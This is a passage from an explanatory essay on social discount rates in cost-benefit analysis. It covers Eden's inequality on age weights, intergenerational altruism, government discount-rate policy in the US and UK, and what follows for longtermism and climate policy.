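The second and third rows use the same pairwise comparisons, all of which favor the younger person. The rows give different results because the comparisons form 3,737 separate networks. Buhai can compare any two people in the same network through a chain of similar people, but to compare people in different networks he has to assume a common scale. The younger group is almost entirely in one network, while the older group is spread over many, so the assumed scale can reverse the overall result. If the scales can shift by a third of one percent, the older group's advantage is no longer certain. With no restriction on the scales, the overall difference could take any value.

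These results limit how one can read Eden's but don't refute them. Her inequality gives a ceiling of 1 when the two rates are equal, so it implies no strong preference for either age in Buhai's main case. At a social discount rate of 2%, his second and third comparisons both favor the younger group by about 0.27, close to the 0.28 that Eden's formula gives for people twenty years apart. But this agreement depends on the assumed common scale or on leaving people out. The comparison of $6 with $100 is therefore about people who are alike in every relevant way except age, and doesn't imply that a government should take money from a poor pensioner and give it to a rich student.

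### Caring about descendants

*The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting* (Eden 2024) shows that the argument for lowering the social discount rate because people care about their children is incomplete. According to that argument, a child's consumption makes both the child and the parent better off, so a planner who adds up everyone's utility has two reasons to provide it. This leaves out the parent's own parents, who benefit from the parent's consumption in the same way.

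Suppose that three generations of equal size follow one another, that each parent gives their child's consumption half the weight of their own, and that the planner doesn't discount later generations. The grandparent's consumption counts once. The parent's and the child's each count one and a half times, because each has a parent who also cares about their consumption. Altruism therefore doesn't change the tradeoff between parent and child. With constant population growth, the effects of altruism cancel exactly, provided the planner doesn't discount later generations too steeply.

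Population growth hasn't been constant, so Eden used historical population figures and United Nations projections to estimate the error from ignoring altruism. If the planner doesn't discount later generations, the social discount rate is at most 0.01 percentage points too high. Even if the planner discounts them at 10% a year, the error is at most 0.15 percentage points.

These results assume that the preferences of dead generations still count, which some philosophers and economists will find odd. If they don't count, and later generations aren't discounted, ignoring altruism makes the rate about 0.25 percentage points too high over 25 years and 0.07 points too high over a century. The correction is small either way, and it makes Eden's original conflict slightly worse. Lowering the social discount rate from 1.5% to 1.25% for sixty years would reduce the $7.41 to about $6.40.

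## What follows for long-run cost-benefit analysis and for longtermism?

Over horizons longer than sixty years, Eden's inequality limits only an average of the age weights at sixty-year intervals. With a market rate of 6%, a society can therefore discount at 1.5% over 120 years and still weigh the ages equally today, but only if its age weight in sixty years is about 0.0055 or less.

Postponing the preference for the young makes it more extreme. A 300-year horizon involves five age weights. If the first four are 1, the fifth can be at most about 0.000002, so $100 given to an 80-year-old 240 years from now is worth no more than a fiftieth of a cent given to a 20-year-old.

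The same inequality also limits how low the discount rate can go. If the market rate stays at 6% and society will never give an 80-year-old less than half the weight of a 20-year-old, its social discount rate must be at least 1.06 × 0.5^(1/60) − 1, or about 4.8%. The next table shows what such limits mean for a benefit of $1 million in 300 years.

| Lowest age weight society accepts | Lowest social discount rate | Most that $1 million in 300 years can be worth today |
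|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3 cents |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 80 cents |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | $2,600 |
| 0.074 | 1.5% | $11,500 |

Halving the age weight doubles the value of the benefit in each of the five sixty-year steps, which multiplies it by 32 overall. This gain is small compared with the effect of the market rate. If the market rate were 2%, the $1 million would be worth up to $2,600 with equal weights and $84,000 with a lowest weight of 0.5.

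### Does the market rate matter in the long run?

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Discounting, Risk and Inequality*, conclude that market rates are very relevant to short-term investments but provide little guidance for long-term ones. Eden says she reaches the opposite conclusion. Both papers split the social discount rate into a part within lives and a part between people, but in different ways.

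To compare a 40-year-old in 2020 with one in 2080, Eden (2021) moves a dollar from the first person to a 20-year-old in 2020, follows the younger person to age 40, moves the dollar to someone who is 20 in 2040, and repeats this until 2080. Fleurbaey and Zuber instead go back to the first person's birth in 1980, across to the second person's birth in 2040, and forward to 2080. Their single step between births replaces all of Eden's steps between age groups.

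Suppose people discount their own consumption at the market rate of 6%, and society discounts at 1.5% a year between births. Today's 20-year-olds pay for a project that benefits 80-year-olds. If the benefit arrives in sixty years, the payers are also the beneficiaries, so the discount rate is 6%. If it arrives in 120 years, the 6% rate applies to sixty years and the 1.5% rate to the other sixty, for an average of about 3.75%. Over 600 years, the average is about 2%. The market rate never applies to more than one lifetime, so it has less effect on the average as the horizon grows.

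Both calculations are correct. Fleurbaey and Zuber treat the discount rate between people born at different times as an ethical choice, and Eden shows that this choice also determines how much weight society gives the old relative to the young. Someone with no view about age can ignore the market rate at long horizons, but anyone who thinks an 80-year-old should never count for less than half as much as a 20-year-old has to take it into account at every horizon.

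### Transfers instead of low-return projects

Caplin and Leahy argue that even a government that cares a great deal about later generations can help them more by moving money from old to young than by funding projects with low returns. They draw on Calvo and Obstfeld and on Eden's 2021 paper.

Suppose a project would take $100 from today's 20-year-olds and return 1.5% a year, paying about $600 to people who are 20 in 120 years. If the market rate is 6%, the government could do this instead:

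1. It leaves the $100 with today's 20-year-olds. When they are 80, it takes $3,300 from them and gives it to people who are then 20.
2. Sixty years later, it takes $109,000 from those recipients, now 80 themselves, and gives it to the 20-year-olds of that time.

Today's 20-year-olds are no worse off than under the project, because at 6% they value $100 now as much as $3,300 at age 80. The next group breaks even for the same reason. The last group receives $109,000 instead of $600. (The sums have to be small relative to people's incomes, since someone who loses much of their consumption in old age will value the rest more highly.)

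A society with a low social discount rate already wants to move money in this direction. Caplin and Leahy argue that once it has made all the transfers it wants, it should judge projects by the market rate. A social discount rate below the market rate is then a sign that the government hasn't made some desirable transfers.

In practice, governments can't make transfers like these freely, and a low-return project may be the best substitute available. Caplin and Leahy accept this, but point out that a project is also a transfer. It has to take from generations that have too much by the government's standards and benefit those that have too little, and if targeting taxes and payments is costly, targeting a project probably is too. They would compare the costs case by case.

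They are less convinced by the argument that a project can lock in a benefit when a government can't bind its successors. They say a policy meant to help future generations should presumably be one that those generations welcome. But this doesn't protect the chain of transfers, because the people who receive $3,300 at 20 could vote at 80 to keep their $109,000, leaving the last group with nothing. A sea wall doesn't depend on each generation of 80-year-olds agreeing to pay the next. A longer horizon gives the chain more chances to break, so the case for low-return projects is probably strongest for the distant benefits that matter most in the discounting debate.

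### One standard or several?

The economist Tyler Cowen favors lower official discount rates, but in a 2023 blog post about Eden's paper he insists that governments apply them consistently, not just to justify particular spending. He asks whether they will also spend less on the elderly and more on the young, or otherwise "obsess over growth-enhancing policies", and clearly expects that they won't. Eden made a similar point in 2021, writing that a government that keeps its social discount rate below the market rate should substantially cut Social Security and Medicare to spend more on schools, child care and playgrounds.

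Eden (2023) describes a way to avoid this. Society could show equal concern for all ages when it redistributes income, take the distant future seriously when it sets climate policy, and defer to people's own preferences about retirement saving. No single ranking of outcomes supports all three policies, so society would have to give up consequentialism in Eden's sense, which requires it to pursue the same objective whatever options it has.

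Using several standards can leave some people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose a climate agency discounts at 1.5% and the market rate is 6%:

1. The agency takes $100 from today's 80-year-olds for a project that will pay today's 20-year-olds $250 when they are 80. It approves, because it needs only $244.
2. The 20-year-olds borrow $7.58 against the $250 at the market rate. Society defers to their choice.
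3. A welfare agency that weighs all ages equally moves the $7.58 to the 80-year-olds, which it considers no worse than leaving it where it was.

The 80-year-olds have lost about $92. The 20-year-olds have gained nothing, and the lenders have earned only what they could have earned elsewhere. A government could avoid this by judging the three decisions together, but it would then need a single standard, so it would again face the choice Eden poses.

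The proposal is more plausible to someone who thinks morality concerns more than outcomes. Cutting a pension that someone has paid into for forty years might wrong that person, while declining to fund a new project wrongs nobody. But this argument is about promises and gives no reason to value an old person's consumption differently in different decisions.

### The rates governments use

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analyzing regulations. Under the 2003 version, they are to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced both with a default rate of 2%, to be updated every three years. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the revision also let the rate fall gradually to 1.1% for very distant effects. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that the budget office rescinded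 the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* attributes the reversal to President Trump's Executive Order 14192.

The Green Book is the British government's manual for judging public spending. In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) set the discount rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75, and 2.5% up to year 125. The 3.5% combines 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic and other systemic risks, and 2% for growing wealth. Projects lasting more than 50 years also need a second calculation without pure time preference, in which £1 million in 300 years is worth about £3,500 today.

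In June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended a rate of 3% for the first 30 years, then 2.5%, then 2.25%, in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury. They proposed dropping the second calculation and having departments show undiscounted benefits over time, so that fairness between generations is discussed separately. The Treasury later announced that it would cut the rate to 3%, with full details due at the October 28 budget, WDEZ reported.

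Officials have partly based these rates on market rates much lower than Eden's 6%. The White House budget office (OMB 2023) derived its 2% rate from the average real yield on Treasury securities over thirty years, 1.7%, plus 0.3 percentage points to adjust for a different measure of inflation. If 2% is the right market rate, discounting at 2% creates no conflict between age groups.

Freeman and Groom also start from a safe rate of 2%, and add 1 percentage point for the risk of an average public project. Their estimate based on private returns would instead add 1.9 points, for a total of 3.9%. If the market rate is 3.9%, Eden's inequality implies that, under their recommended schedule, $100 for an 80-year-old is worth no more to society than $51 for a 20-year-old. With Eden's 6% as the market rate, the $51 falls to $15.

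### Climate policy over 2,000 years

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important moral priorities today. Longtermists usually deny that a life matters less because it begins later, so Eden's result applies to their view if people discount their own futures.

Eden illustrates the stakes with an existing model of the economy and the climate, in which production uses oil, coal or green energy and carbon emissions reduce later productivity. She compares a planner who discounts later generations at 4% with one who discounts them at 0.1%. In both cases people discount their own futures at 4%, and γ = 1. The planner with the 0.1% rate uses up natural resources more slowly, but gives 80-year-olds only a tenth of what 20-year-olds consume.

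From about 800 years onward, people of every age consume more under the patient planner than under the impatient one. After 2,000 years, 80-year-olds consume 13 times as much, and average consumption is 56 times as high. A longtermist can fairly reply to Eden that even 80-year-olds, the group the patient planner disfavors, end up far better off, though they don't begin to gain for about eight centuries.

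How much the 13-fold gain matters depends on γ. In the model, productivity grows 2% a year, so over 2,000 years it grows by a factor of more than 10^17. If γ = 1, multiplying a person's consumption by 13 adds the same amount of utility however rich they are. If γ = 2, the same increase adds almost nothing for people that rich. The example therefore supports patience much more strongly for someone who accepts γ = 1 than for someone who accepts γ = 2.

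### Extinction and other large changes

In Eden's model, every generation has the same number of people, whatever society does. The model can be used to compare ways of sharing consumption among generations, but not to value preventing human extinction, which affects whether later generations exist.

Fleurbaey and Zuber show what such a valuation requires. They ask how much someone alive today should pay for a small reduction in the probability of a catastrophe. If the same people live either way, and the catastrophe would make only a small difference to their consumption, the answer depends on the discounted sum of their losses. If the catastrophe would prevent people from existing, each additional life adds a term:

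(u(c) − ū) / u′(c₀)

Here u(c) is the additional person's utility, and u′(c₀) is the value of an extra dollar to the person who pays. The critical level, ū, is the utility above which an additional life makes the world better. This formula applies to a utilitarian society that doesn't discount later lives, so it doesn't matter when the additional person lives.

Suppose that γ = 1, and that the payer and the additional person both consume twenty times the amount that makes life just worth living. If ū is zero, the additional life is worth three times the payer's lifetime consumption. If ū equals the payer's utility, the additional life is worth nothing, and if ū is higher, the life has negative value. The case for preventing extinction therefore depends much more on the choice of ū, a question in population ethics, than on the discount rate for consumption. Caplin and Leahy's alternative can't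 be applied here either, because no chain of transfers can reach people who never exist.

Discount rates can also mislead when a policy changes how rich future people are but not which people will live. Eden, following Stern, warned in 2021 that a social discount rate applies only to small changes along a given growth path, and that uncontrolled climate change could put humanity on a different one. Suppose that γ = 1, society doesn't discount later lives, and consumption will grow 2% a year for a century, to 7.2 times today's level. A catastrophe would instead leave consumption at half of today's level in that final year. Discounted at the rate for the growing economy, that year's loss is worth 0.93 times today's annual consumption. Comparing utility in the two scenarios puts it at 2.67 times today's annual consumption. The second figure is almost three times the first because the usual rate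 values each lost unit of consumption as if the victims were still rich. Freeman and Groom likewise recommend a full welfare analysis, instead of a standard rate, for projects that could change the growth of the economy and for effects more than 125 years away.

Eden also cautions that a forecast of slower growth can justify a lower long-run discount rate without any preference for the young. Suppose that people and society both discount utility at 4%, γ = 1, and growth is 2% for sixty years and zero afterward. The social discount rate is then 6% for the first sixty years and 4% for the next sixty, or about 5% on average. This average is below today's market rate of 6%, even though society gives all ages equal weight. It should be compared with the average market rate over the whole 120 years, which is also about 5%.

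### What longtermists can accept or reject

A longtermist doesn't have to favor a low discount rate on consumption. If people don't discount their own futures, γ = 3 and growth is 2%, the market rate and the social discount rate are both about 6%, even though society counts every generation equally. A benefit of $1 million in 300 years is then worth less than 2 cents now, because the recipients will be about 380 times as rich as people today. Their lives still count as much as ours, and the consumption of the old still counts as much as that of the young.

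A society that counts generations equally gives the same weight to old and young people who consume the same amount only if people don't discount their own futures. If they discount at 4%, it gives an 80-year-old about a tenth of the weight of a 20-year-old. This is true even for someone who cares more about future lives than future dollars. A longtermist who finds this unequal weighting unacceptable can overrule people's choices about saving, give strong priority to people with worse lives, or use different standards for different decisions. Giving priority to the worse off avoids the problem only while the economy grows. It also reduces the value of making future people richer, though not necessarily the value of their existence.

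The longtermist can also accept the low age weight, perhaps because everyone who lives long enough gets the advantage of being young. This doesn't commit them to cutting every pension because, as Buhai shows, a social discount rate alone doesn't determine how to rank old and young people who differ in wealth, health or access to credit. But if an old and a young person are alike in these respects and only one can receive the money, this longtermist has to favor the young person, even if the old person would receive several times as much.
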